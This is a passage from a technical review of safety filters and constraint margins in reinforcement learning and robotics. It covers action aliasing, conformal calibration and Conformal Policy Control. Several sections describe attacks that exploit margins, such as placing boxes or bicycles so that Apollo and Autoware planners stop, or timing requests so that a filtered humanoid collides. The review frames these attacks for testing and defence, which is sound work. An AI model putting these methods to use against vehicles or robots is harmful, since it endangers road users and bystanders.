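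A system may still need its filter even if the filter rarely intervenes in normal conditions. When Haroon and colleagues made the cart-pole 30% lighter than in training, a policy that had hardly used the filter triggered it in 14% of steps, though every episode still ended safely.

### Action aliasing

Policies have little reason to stay away from the edge of the safe set if they pay nothing for interventions. Suppose the barrier filter lets the robot close the gap to a person by at most 10 cm. Proposals of 15, 30 and 100 cm all become 10 cm, so they lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. If a critic predicts the future reward *Q* of each proposal perfectly, then

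$$Q(x,a)=Q\big(x,\Phi(x,a)\big).$$

Beyond the edge, the critic's predictions don't change in the direction of the correction, so the policy doesn't learn that proposing 100 cm is worse than proposing 15 cm, even though the 100 cm proposal would be far more dangerous without the filter.

Aliasing can also reduce reward. Suppose the best move is to close the gap by 4 cm, but the policy proposes 30 cm and the filter executes 10 cm. Changing the proposal to 29 or 31 cm doesn't change the result, so training gets no signal that a smaller move would be better. The policy can still learn parts of the action that the filter leaves unchanged, such as how far to move sideways, because they still affect the reward.

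### Filtering the environment or the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with a barrier filter or any other filter that picks the closest safe action. In the first, the learning algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment, and the critic evaluates the policy's proposals. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and the critic evaluates the actions it executes. Let π be the network's proposal and θ its parameters. For a deterministic policy, which always proposes the same action in the same state, training averages these gradients over the states the policy visits:

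$$\text{filter in the environment:}\quad \nabla_\theta\pi(x)\;\nabla_{a}Q(x,a),$$

$$\text{filter in the policy:}\quad \nabla_\theta\pi(x)\;\nabla_{a}\Phi(x,a)\;\nabla_{a'}Q(x,a'),\qquad a'=\Phi(x,a).$$

Both approaches lose the same gradient information. When the filter is part of the environment, the gradient of *Q* is zero in the direction of the correction. When the filter is part of the policy, the filter's own gradient is zero, because a small change to the 30 cm input still produces a 10 cm output.

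In principle, both approaches can reach the same best return. Markgraf and colleagues also prove that the two approaches produce identical updates for algorithms such as A2C, which use a stochastic policy and a critic that evaluates only states. For deterministic policies, aliasing does more harm when the filter is in the policy, because the filter's gradient is exactly zero in directions where the true values are flat. With the other approach, errors in the critic may give its predictions a slight slope in those directions, which can keep the policy changing.

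The experiments supported this analysis. Markgraf and colleagues tried both approaches on a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task with obstacles and a building's energy management, with seven training runs each. With the deterministic algorithm TD3, putting the filter in the environment gave clearly higher returns on every task except the pendulum, where the results were similar. When the filter was in the policy, several runs never converged.

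The usual remedy for a filter in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the squared size of the correction:

$$w\,\lVert a-\Phi(x,a)\rVert^2.$$

The robot then loses more for proposing 100 cm than for proposing 15 cm, so training has a direction to follow. The weight *w* sets the penalty's strength. When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the filter's missing gradient, so researchers add the squared correction directly to the quantity that training minimizes. This added term pulls proposals only as far as the edge of the safe set and doesn't account for later steps. Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, which predicts the total of future corrections and can therefore guide the policy into the interior of the safe set.

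Each remedy fixed the convergence problems. On each task, at least one of them performed as well as or better than a penalized filter in the environment. The penalty critic was better on the pendulum, drone and energy tasks, while the direct penalty was better at navigation, where the best route passes close to obstacles. But putting the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

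These penalties change the objective the policy is trained on. With A2C, every remedy slightly lowered the return on the navigation task. The comparison also used the best of four penalty weights for each method, and engineers would have to find that weight by experiment.

### The case for relying on the filter

If the filter is always present, a policy that can't manage without it may do no harm. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter doesn't even reduce the best achievable reward. A perfect filter uses the largest possible safe set, replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. Writing Φ∘π for policy π with the filter applied to its proposals, their result is

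$$\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\Phi\circ\pi)\;=\;\max_{\pi\text{ safe}}\;J_r(\pi).$$

The left-hand side is at least as large as the right because the filter leaves every safe policy unchanged. It can't be larger because filtering any policy produces a safe policy.

The theorem assumes that the system starts inside the safe set, rewards are bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. The same filter must also stay in place after training. Under these conditions, the filtered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on such processes also converges on this one. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and the final policies performed as well as or better than policies trained without a filter.

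This result is compatible with action aliasing, because the theorem concerns the best policy that exists, while aliasing affects whether training finds it. The theorem also doesn't imply that an optimal policy will be safe without the filter. If the robot's best safe move is 10 cm, a policy that proposes 10 cm and one that proposes 100 cm perform equally well behind the filter. Without the filter, the second policy could drive the robot into someone.

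### A game against opponents

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend the argument to games in which an opponent may try to take advantage of a robot's weaknesses. They measure a policy's exploitability, which is how much worse it does against its most damaging opponent than it would if both sides played perfectly:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi)=V^*-\min_{\pi'}J(\pi,\pi').$$

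*V*\* is the result of perfect play by both sides, and *J*(π, π′) is the expected result of policy π against opponent π′. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone, and both policies have an exploitability of zero.

Wu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the game with filters is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players are limited to safe policies. If a player could gain by switching to another safe policy, a perfect filter would leave that policy unchanged, so the same gain would be available in the game with filters. The theorem requires perfect filters for both players and a safe starting state, and it doesn't rule out that an opponent could do better with an unsafe policy.

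They tested the idea with a touchdown game for two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots on a 5.2 by 3 m field. Each robot tries to reach the opposite end first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a second version, one robot attacks and the other defends until time runs out.

Safety to Competence (S2C) first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. The filter consists of a safety critic and a fallback policy. It searches near the proposed action for one that the critic accepts, and uses the fallback if it finds none. S2C then trains the playing policy behind this filter and keeps the filter in place after training.

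The researchers compared S2C with four methods that train a policy for safety and play at the same time. One ends the episode at a violation, another penalizes violations, and the other two, CPO and a Lagrangian method, use a cost budget. They tested each method with and without S2C's filter added after training, giving eight baselines. The table gives the percentage of simulated games won, then the percentage without a safety violation, averaged over five training seeds.

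| Method | Race, no filter | Race, filter | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | – | 76.5; 90.0 | – | 77.5; 87.9 |
| Early ending | 56.0; 84.2 | 51.3; 87.6 | 68.1; 69.7 | 46.0; 69.1 |
| Penalty | 52.8; 75.9 | 53.5; 89.2 | 51.4; 68.9 | 41.6; 76.6 |
| CPO | 37.6; 65.3 | 40.5; 84.3 | 22.3; 46.9 | 30.6; 71.4 |
| Lagrangian | 37.2; 69.1 | 44.6; 91.5 | 63.0; 67.6 | 49.5; 75.7 |

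S2C won the most games in both versions. In the race, the strongest opponent S2C faced had a win rate against it 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. For the other methods, this gap was 54 to 75 points. Some of the opponents had no filter, so this is modest evidence that S2C also copes with reckless play. But the test used only the nine methods as opponents. An opponent trained specifically to beat S2C might do better, so S2C could be more exploitable than this result suggests.

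Adding a filter to a policy that had trained without one often worked badly. In the attack-and-defence game, it cut the early-ending method's win rate from 68% to 46% and made no real difference to its safety. Wu and colleagues explain that such policies keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter keeps interrupting them. They don't report how S2C's policy plays without its filter, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how much the policy depends on the filter.

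A real robot also played against a human opponent, with ten trials in each role. As attacker, S2C scored in seven trials and avoided violations in eight. As defender, it held out in seven and avoided violations in nine. The early-ending method came next, scoring in five trials and holding out in six, but its differences from S2C are too small to be conclusive. CPO had no violations as defender, but only because it crossed the field without challenging the human, and it never held out. None of the four competing methods used the filter in these trials.

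### When the filter makes mistakes

Even with the filter, S2C broke a safety rule in about one in ten simulated touchdown games. A perfect filter would have prevented every violation regardless of the policy. In the attack-and-defence game, the same filter kept 88% of S2C's games free of violations but only 69% to 77% of the other methods' games, so safety still depended on the policy. Wu and colleagues say that a guarantee for imperfect filters remains an open problem.

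A filter that blocks safe actions lowers reward but injures nobody. A filter that lets unsafe actions through breaks the second half of the proof by Oh and colleagues, because the executed policy may no longer be safe and can earn more than any safe policy. Training then favours the actions that the filter wrongly accepts, just as it favours routes whose danger a cost critic underestimates. In the touchdown game a violation means defeat, so rewarding wins discourages the policy from using these gaps, but a delivery robot rewarded only for speed has no such incentive.

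Relying on the filter is risky even if the policy never learns to exploit the filter's mistakes. Suppose the delivery robot's filter misses one unsafe proposal in 10,000, each trip lasts 1,000 steps, and misses are independent. If the policy proposes one unsafe action per trip, the filter will miss an unsafe action about once in 10,000 trips. If the policy proposes unsafe actions in 60% of steps, which is within the range of the PPO runs on Haroon and colleagues' pendulum, the filter will miss at least one in about 6% of trips.

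Filters designed by hand can have gaps too, as the speeding spacecraft showed. Haroon and colleagues state that their shield keeps the tilt within its threshold by construction, but their proof covers only a simplified linear model, in which the backup controller never increases an energy-like measure of the whole state. They acknowledge that the tilt itself could still grow for a while.

Penalizing the policy when the filter intervenes is worthwhile even if the filter will always be present, because an imperfect filter can miss unsafe proposals and the penalty reduces how many it has to catch. If the filter were perfect, the penalty would reduce reward without making the system safer.

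## Formal margins as attack surfaces

A policy that works behind a safety filter gives other people a way to influence it, because they can learn what makes the filter step in. The two people who pin the delivery robot in a corner, for example, make use of its half-metre rule. The case that margins create an attack surface rests on three premises:

1. A margin makes a system react to situations that aren't dangerous.
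2. An outsider can create such situations cheaply.
3. The reaction costs something or leads the system into danger.

If all three are true, a margin lets an outsider partly control a system without breaking into it. The result may be a loss of service or a loss of safety, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. The robot in the corner delivers nothing but hurts nobody, whereas a robot that backs away from one person into another hurts someone.

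### Stopping for an empty lane

Any useful safety margin makes a robot react to some situations that aren't dangerous. A robot that kept its distance only when contact was certain would have no allowance for sensor error. It is unclear how harmless a situation can be and still trigger a reaction.

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for such situations in self-driving software. They tested three planners, the components that decide whether to keep driving, stop or change lanes. Two were from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system (versions 3.0 and 5.0), and the third was from Autoware, another open-source system.

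Wan and colleagues wrote rules they call planning invariants so that their testing tool, PlanFuzz, can tell a needless stop from a sensible one. One requires the car to keep driving if every stationary object lies completely outside its lane. PlanFuzz adds objects to recorded drives from a simulator and moves any that break the rule's conditions. It then measures how close the planner's internal comparisons came to a decision to stop, and varies the most promising arrangements.

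PlanFuzz found nine flaws. Eight could keep a car from reaching its destination, and the ninth caused an emergency stop. One of the nine was probably a programming error, but Wan and colleagues traced the rest to overcautious parameters or logic. Three of these came from buffers around objects or the paths of other vehicles, and five came from cautious assumptions about what nearby vehicles, pedestrians and parked bicycles would do.

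One of the buffer flaws takes only a line of arithmetic. Apollo 5.0 kept 0.4 m clear of stationary objects on each side and assumed a vehicle 2.11 m wide, so with objects at both edges of a lane it needed

$$2.11+2\times 0.4=2.91\ \text{m}.$$

The Apollo driving software needed 80 cm for its two buffers, so it treated any lane narrower than 2.91 m as blocked. Urban lanes can be as narrow as 2.7 m, which leaves the car 59 cm to spare. On a single-lane road that narrow, the car would stop in front of an empty lane and stay there. Autoware's buffer was 1.2 m, and objects beside the road could make it treat a single lane up to 4.35 m wide as blocked.

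Apollo's guesses about other road users relied on similar thresholds. When planning a lane change, it treated a nearby vehicle as being in the way if any part of the vehicle was within 2.5 m of the middle of the target lane. Suppose both lanes are 3.5 m wide and a car 2.11 m wide is following Apollo in the middle of the same lane. The car's nearest side is 3.5 − 1.055 = 2.445 m from the middle of the target lane, so Apollo gives up the lane change even though the target lane is empty. At stop signs, Apollo waited for bicycles that had arrived first, and it counted bicycles up to 5 m from the middle of a lane, so it could wait forever for bicycles parked beside the road.

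All three planners follow hand-written rules, so these results don't show how a learned policy would behave. But a learned policy behind a filter with the same buffer would stop at the same boxes. Training could even make the policy easier to stop, because a policy that has learned to drive close to its limits leaves less room before the filter reacts.

Real robotaxis aren't cautious in every respect either, so an outsider can't count on one to yield just because it keeps a wide buffer around boxes. *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (Potter) describes a driverless Waymo car that met a police traffic break on a California freeway on 6 November 2026. The car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and gave up after officers closed the gap. California regulators banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways that month after a series of incidents, including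 this one, according to *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan).

### Boxes, bicycles and impatient drivers

The situations that PlanFuzz found are easy to create with cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, a pedestrian on the pavement or an ordinary car in its own lane. Nobody has to tamper with the vehicle, and most of the objects could be there by accident.

Wan and colleagues reproduced three of the flaws in a simulator running the complete driving software. In the Autoware case, the car was still stopped in front of the boxes after about 30 minutes, and nothing in the code would have made it move. They also recorded sensor data while a person drove a real car past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside a 3.5 m lane marked out in a car park. When they ran Autoware on the recorded data, it detected both objects correctly and returned a stop decision in every frame.

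Finding a flaw in the first place takes more knowledge. PlanFuzz reads the planner's source code, which is public for Apollo and Autoware but not for commercial robotaxis. In tests that began from starting points known to lead to a flaw, using the code mainly made the search faster. PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find the flaw, while a version that placed objects at random, subject to the same invariants, took 208 seconds but still found all nine.

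Wan and colleagues reported the flaws to 24 companies that develop self-driving vehicles, but it is unclear whether anyone has fixed them. The flaws in Apollo 5.0 were still present in 6.0, the latest version when the paper appeared. Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects*, which documents a newer, separate codebase, lists minimum side margins of 0.2 m for most objects and 0.7 m for parked vehicles. Smaller margins for some objects would reduce the problem but not remove it. If these margins applied on both sides of a car 2.11 m wide, boxes would block only lanes narrower than 2.51 m, but parked vehicles would block lanes narrower than 3.51 m.

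Human drivers have taken advantage of cautious self-driving cars on real roads. Wan and colleagues cite reports from 2016 to 2019 in which Waymo, Uber and Volvo described drivers "bullying" the cars or worried that they would. Waymo's cars had trouble pulling away from stop signs because other drivers kept going ahead of them. Those drivers didn't need to see the source code because they knew from experience that the car would wait.

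More recent reports show how disruptive a stationary robotaxi can be, but not that anyone stopped one on purpose. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, describes 23 Waymo cars queued behind one van in San Francisco. The van had apparently parked in a traffic lane, and a double solid line kept the cars from passing it. That line is a traffic rule, not a safety buffer, but the episode shows how one parked vehicle can hold up many cars that follow the same rule. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars at an intersection before she called the police.

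These stops interrupt service for passengers, delay the traffic behind them, and can endanger people outside the car. Wan and colleagues point to emergency braking on a motorway exit and to a car that blocks the way out of a fire station. In a video they discuss, a Waymo car stuck near traffic cones forced other drivers into the oncoming lane, and remote operators' help made things worse. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation which found that robotaxis had disrupted emergency responders. The evidence for loss of service is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that people deliberately use safety margins to cause it is thinner and mostly older.

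### A humanoid that hits what its filter should avoid

Loss of safety is harder to establish, because the outsider must get the protected system itself to do harm. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) attempted this with humanoid robots, testing seven filter algorithms that make minimal corrections, as barrier filters do. Their attacks leave the robot's readings accurate, unlike Liu and colleagues' attacks on what a policy observes. The attacker is an ordinary user who makes a permitted request. The robot carries it out safely but ends up in a state from which its next task goes wrong.

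The filters rely on a safety index φ, which is positive when the robot is too close to an obstacle or approaching it too fast. A simple version is

$$\varphi=d_{\min}-d-k\,\dot d,$$

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, $\dot d$ is the rate at which that distance changes, $d_{\min}$ is the required distance and *k* is a constant. Once φ is positive, the filter makes it fall at no less than a set speed *D*, called the escape rate. With $\ddot d$ for the acceleration away from the obstacle, this requires

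$$\dot d+k\,\ddot d\ge D.$$

An arm can satisfy the condition while still moving towards the obstacle ($\dot d < 0$), as long as it is slowing down quickly enough. If the escape rate is too low, the arm can therefore make contact while the filter's condition holds throughout. If the escape rate is too high, the condition may require more than the motors can deliver, and then no permitted action satisfies it.

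Suppose the filter intervenes when a robot's hand is 5 cm from a shelf and approaching at 1 m/s, with *k* set to 0.1 seconds and a maximum braking rate of 15 m/s². Full braking would stop the hand in 3.3 cm. But the filter brakes only as hard as its condition requires, and the condition requires less braking as the hand slows.

| Escape rate | Initial braking required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 11 m/s² | The hand hits the shelf |
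| 0.45 m/s | 14.5 m/s² | The hand stops about 3 mm short |
| 1.00 m/s | 20 m/s² | No permitted action satisfies the filter |

Only escape rates between about 0.40 and 0.50 m/s work. If the hand approaches at 1.1 m/s, no escape rate works, although full braking would still stop the hand in about 4 cm. An outsider who can influence the robot's speed or posture can therefore make a previously adequate setting fail.

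Bao and colleagues saw the same pattern in one of their simulated attacks. Raising the escape rate first prevented the failure, but the failure returned beyond a certain value. At the higher rate, the part of the arm nearest the obstacle changed from the wrist to the elbow, which couldn't move away fast enough to meet the requirement. Some of the seven filters relax their conditions when they can't satisfy them all. These filters always produce an action, but it may not be safe, and the attacks worked on them too.

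The filters also plan only one step ahead, so they may resolve the current problem by moving the robot into a position with no safe way out.

### How much the humanoid results prove

Bao and colleagues first searched for failures in a simulated room with a single obstacle, and found at least one for each of the seven filters. They then picked one scenario per filter at random and repeated it on a Unitree G1 humanoid, using only its upper body and a stationary obstacle. The failures carried over to the real robot. In the case they describe in detail, the arm reached its goal safely without the extra request but hit the obstacle when the request was added.

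A further experiment measured how easily a computer can find such requests. SIREN, the researchers' search program, tests possible requests in simulation and concentrates on the kinds that have caused trouble. It found 3,277 successful attacks, 1.86 times the 1,760 found by a random search with the same number of trials. The ratio is given as three in the paper's abstract, which the results don't support. The text also lists 35 scenarios where the results table lists 40, but the reported success rates of 65.5% and 35.2% match 40 scenarios with 125 trials each.

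The random search's success rate may be the more worrying figure. In these scenarios, about a third of randomly chosen extra requests made the robot fail at its original task, so an innocent user could have caused the same failures. But the researchers chose scenarios already known to be vulnerable, and they say they can't estimate how common such scenarios are.

The attacker also knows a great deal, including the filter's settings, the positions of the obstacles and the robot's next task. The experiments leave out errors in the robot's perception, which could make an attack fail. The tested filters aren't yet standard on commercial humanoids.

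The attack counts combine loss of safety with loss of service. A run counts as a successful attack if the robot collides with something, gets stuck, or runs out of time, so the 3,277 attacks are not all collisions.

Bao and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms can themselves become a source of risk, but their experiments don't establish this because they never ran the attacks with the filter off. In the single-obstacle tests, they deliberately put the obstacle where the robot's body would pass on its way to the original goal, so an unfiltered robot would probably have hit it too. These collisions therefore show that the filter failed to prevent harm, but not that it caused any. A robot that gets stuck is better evidence against the filter, since an unfiltered robot would have kept moving. However, getting stuck is only a loss of service unless the robot falls or blocks someone's way.

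### Protections that get in each other's way

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on a car with and without protection. The car ran OpenPilot, an open-source system that steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. The attacks used false sensor data to make the car misjudge the distance to the vehicle ahead, the curve it should steer, or both.

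The table shows the share of accidents that different protections prevented, with about 120 runs for each figure. The driver is a computer model that reacts after 2.5 seconds. The command limits cap acceleration at 2 m/s² and braking at 3.5 m/s². Automatic emergency braking used either the falsified data or its own sensor.

| Protection | Distance attacks | Steering attacks | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
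| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency braking, own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, limits and braking, falsified data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, limits and braking, own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

Under the combined attack, the driver alone prevented more accidents than the driver with any set of additional protections. Chen and colleagues blame the emergency braking, which overrides the driver's inputs, but the share of accidents prevented had already fallen to 38% when they added the command limits, and it rose again when they added the braking. They didn't test the driver and the braking without the limits, so their results don't show what the braking does on its own. It is also unclear why the limits would lower the share so much here when they made little difference in the other two kinds of attack.

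The experiment supports the idea that an extra safety limit can make a system less safe under attack. But every combination was much better than no protection, which led to an accident in every run. The attacks targeted the car's perception, not its safety limits, so attacks designed to trigger the limits or the brakes might have produced a different ranking.

### Faulty margins, or margins as such?

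The humanoid failures come largely from badly chosen parameters and one-step planning, not from margins. A perfect filter, like the one in the proof by Oh and colleagues, would have slowed the arm in time, and no request it permitted could have led the arm into a trap. Bao and colleagues accept that the mathematical guarantees hold when the parameters are correct, but add that no general method finds correct parameters for every task and environment, and that filters which plan ahead and always have a safe action available are still a research problem. Until engineers have such filters, flawed parameters remain an attack surface for anyone who uses a filter.

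The same reply doesn't work for loss of service. A car 2.11 m wide with a buffer of *b* metres on each side won't pass between objects less than 2.11 + 2*b* metres apart. Better engineering can make needless stops rarer, but any buffer above zero, even a well-chosen one, will stop the car at some gaps it could physically fit through.

Shrinking the margin may be worse than leaving it alone. Wan and colleagues warn that developers may have tuned the existing buffers for safety, so smaller ones could cause collisions. They suggest adjusting the buffer to the car's speed, because a slow car needs less room. If Apollo reduced its buffer from 0.4 m to 0.25 m at walking pace, it would need 2.61 m and could creep through a 2.7 m lane with boxes at both edges. The boxes would delay the car instead of stopping it permanently. Choosing the adjustment is difficult because the safe distance also depends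 on the road, the vehicle and the movements of other people.

Bao and colleagues note that a conventional emergency stop, the obvious safeguard when something goes wrong, can make a humanoid fall over. They suggest that robots refuse new requests during a scheduled sequence of tasks, which would make attacks harder to time but would also make the robots less flexible.

Publishing attacks can also make systems safer, because developers can use the same tools before attackers do. Wan and colleagues designed PlanFuzz for developers, and they prepared the code for it in less than an hour with fewer than 50 lines. Such a tool can find flaws but can't prove that none remain.

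Developers also need to know which failures they could have prevented. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated road user to cause collisions with a self-driving system, then checked whether a model of a careful and competent driver would have avoided each one. In city traffic, their main driver model would have avoided 88.7% of the collisions, and two other models would have avoided 79.7% and 97.1%. In roundabouts, the main model would have avoided only 57.5%. A developer can work on the avoidable collisions first instead of adding margins against those that no careful driver could have prevented.

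### The missing comparison

To test whether a margin makes a system less safe under attack, researchers would need to attack the same system with the margin, with a smaller one and with none. They should search for new attacks on each version with the same effort, because reusing attacks designed against the filter would make the unprotected version look safer than it is. They should also count collisions and stoppages separately, and measure both in ordinary use as well as under attack.

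Let $h_0$ and $h_m$ be the collision rates on ordinary trips without and with the margin, and let $a_0$ and $a_m$ be the corresponding rates on trips under attack. If the margin reduces collisions in both cases, it improves safety however common attacks are. If it helps on ordinary trips but does harm under attack, it increases the total number of collisions only when the share of trips under attack exceeds

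$$p^*=\frac{h_0-h_m}{(h_0-h_m)+(a_m-a_0)}.$$

Suppose a margin cuts the delivery robot's collisions on ordinary trips from 10 to 1 per million, but raises them on attacked trips from 10 to 1,000 per million. Then *p*\*, the break-even share of attacked trips, is 9/(9 + 990), or about 0.9%. The margin is worth keeping unless attackers interfere with more than about one trip in 110.

Researchers could begin by replaying the existing attacks on the humanoid with the filter switched off. If the arm still hits the same obstacle, the filter failed to prevent the collision but did not cause it. Collisions that happen only with the filter on would be the first direct evidence from these robots that a margin can put a system in danger.

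## Constraint designs that keep their protection under optimization

Outsiders have to search for a margin's weak points, but training tends to find them without anyone looking, because they are often where the extra reward is. To resist this, a design must keep its guarantee for the policy that training selects, not just for the policy on which engineers calibrated the margin. Let *D* be the data they use to set the margin and $\hat\pi_D$ the policy they end up with. They need

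$$\Pr\big(J_c(\hat\pi_D)\le d\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Two things can go wrong between calibration and deployment. Optimization tends to select policies whose costs the data happen to understate, an effect called the optimizer's curse. A new policy also changes the situations the robot gets into, so data collected under the old policy may no longer apply. A uniform confidence bound addresses the optimizer's curse, but the change in situations can still invalidate the bound.

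### Conformal calibration, and why a new policy breaks it

Suppose the delivery robot has a model that predicts where a pedestrian will walk. Its engineers record 99 walks and measure the largest distance between the predicted and actual path in each. They use the 90th smallest of these errors as a safety radius *r*. If the next walk comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than *r*. The robot stays 0.5 m plus *r* away from the predicted path.

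Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the distribution of the errors. It assumes only that the new case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the new and recorded cases is equally likely.

Training breaks this assumption. If the engineers use *r* to train a faster policy, people will react to a faster robot, and the new errors may be larger than those used to calibrate *r*. Recalibrating gives a new radius, which changes the policy again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

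Calibration can even make a safe system unsafe. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, construct a system that starts at a position *x* between 0 and 1 and must keep *x* at or above 0. The engineers' model has the effect of the command *u* backwards:

$$\text{model: }\;\dot x=u,\qquad \text{reality: }\;\dot x=-(1+x)\,u.$$

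The original policy always applies *u* = −0.3, which moves the system away from the boundary, so it is safe by luck. Over two seconds, the 90% quantile of the model's error is 1.34. The engineers use this quantile as the margin in a barrier filter, which then requires *u* ≥ 1.34 − 0.5*x*. The filter replaces the harmless command with one between 0.84 and 1.34, and the system crosses the boundary from every starting point. The model's error under the new commands is about 2.5 or more, so the margin no longer covers it.

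Without a margin, the same filter would keep this system safe, because it would never issue a positive command. The example is artificial, since few engineers would get the direction of a motor wrong, but it shows that a correctly calibrated margin can cause a failure once it changes the policy.

### A radius that grows with the update

The remedy in both papers is to enlarge the radius in proportion to the change in policy. Let $q_j$ be the radius calibrated on the current policy $\pi_j$. The next radius must satisfy

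$$r_{j+1}\;\ge\;q_j+b\,\lVert\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert,$$

where the last factor is the largest change in any control command and *b* limits how far a pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change.

The new policy itself depends on $r_{j+1}$, so the engineers also need a limit on how strongly the policy responds to the radius. Multiplying the two limits gives a single number, κ. If κ is below 1 and the calibrated radius is no larger than the one in use, the smallest radius that is certain to be large enough is

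$$r_{j+1}=\frac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

Suppose the robot starts with a radius of 2 m, calibration gives 0.8 m, and κ is 0.3. The robot may reduce its radius only to 1.08 m. If the next calibration also gives 0.8 m, it may reduce the radius to 0.86 m.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested this with a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The pedestrian was supposed to stay within the radius at least 90% of the time. With the extra term, coverage met that target after every update while the radius shrank to about 0.78. When they recalibrated without the extra term, coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had settled. A radius calibrated only once also lost nearly all its coverage.

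A method can lose coverage and still be safe. In a second test, a quadcopter flew among five others, and all four methods avoided every collision. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so they reacted little to changes in the first one's policy, and coverage didn't collapse with recalibration alone. In the 2026 paper's maze of 17 obstacles, the target was again 90%. The model's error stayed within the margin in 99.8% of runs with the extra term, 87.2% with recalibration alone, and 66.8% with a single calibration, but all three methods were safe in every run. Coverage missed its target in the maze without the extra term, but neither test shows that the term prevents accidents.

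The guarantee depends on κ, which is hard to know for human pedestrians. The theoretical value of *b* grows exponentially with the length of the run, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating it from data instead, although this lowers the confidence of the guarantee somewhat. Their proof that the radius settles applies only when κ is below one third, so it doesn't explain why the radius settled in the quadcopter test, where κ was 0.6.

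The guarantee also covers only one update at a time. If each update has a 5% chance of a bad calibration, the risks add up to 100% after 20 updates, and the theory no longer provides a guarantee for all 20 together.

### Conformal Policy Control

Engineers don't need to bound people's reactions if the policy affects outcomes only through the actions it chooses. They can calculate exactly how much more often a new policy takes each action than the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to set how far the new policy may depart from one already known to be safe.

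Let π₀ be the safe policy, π₁ the optimized one, and ℓ the loss from action *a* in situation *x*. Trips made under π₀ can be reweighted to estimate the risk of π₁:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[\ell(x,a)]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_1(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\ell(x,a)\right].$$

Conformal Policy Control (CPC) caps this ratio at a number β and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one:

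$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi_1(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

A very small β gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimized policy.

Suppose the robot's safe policy takes the glass corridor on 10% of trips and the main corridor on the rest, while the optimized policy takes the glass corridor on 90%. Trips exceed the limit of 25 close steps 20% of the time in the glass corridor and 2% of the time in the main one, so the risk is 3.8% under the safe policy and 18.2% under the optimized policy. The building's managers will accept a 10% risk. With β at 0.8, the capped weights are 0.08 for the glass corridor and 0.10 for the main one, so the robot takes the glass corridor on four trips in nine, and its risk is exactly 10%.

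The engineers don't know these risks, so they must estimate them from trips under the safe policy. Suppose they have 500 trips, of which 50 used the glass corridor (10 over the limit) and 450 used the main one (9 over). For β = 0.8, they give each glass-corridor trip a weight of 4.44 and each main-corridor trip a weight of 0.62, which gives an estimated risk of 10%. CPC then adds an imaginary trip that goes over the limit and has the largest weight, to account for the next trip. This raises the estimate to 10.8%, so a β of 0.8 is too high. The engineers have to stop at a β of about 0.68, where the robot takes the glass corridor on 40% of trips and its true risk is 9.3%.

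CPC tries values of β from the smallest upwards and stops at the first one that fails. It can't skip a failing value to reach a larger one that happens to look safe, which limits the effect of the optimizer's curse. If losses lie between 0 and *B* and the tolerance is α, the chosen policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]\;\le\;\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where ε is the average relative change in β when one recorded case is replaced by another. If α is 10%, *B* is 1 and ε is 5%, the guaranteed risk is 14.5%.

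The theorem doesn't depend on how the new policy was trained, so a stronger optimizer doesn't weaken it as long as β stays stable. It requires that the first policy's true risk be within the tolerance and that situations keep arising with the same frequencies. A robot that never took the glass corridor under its safe policy won't take it under CPC either, because β times a probability of zero is zero.

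### Where CPC has been tried

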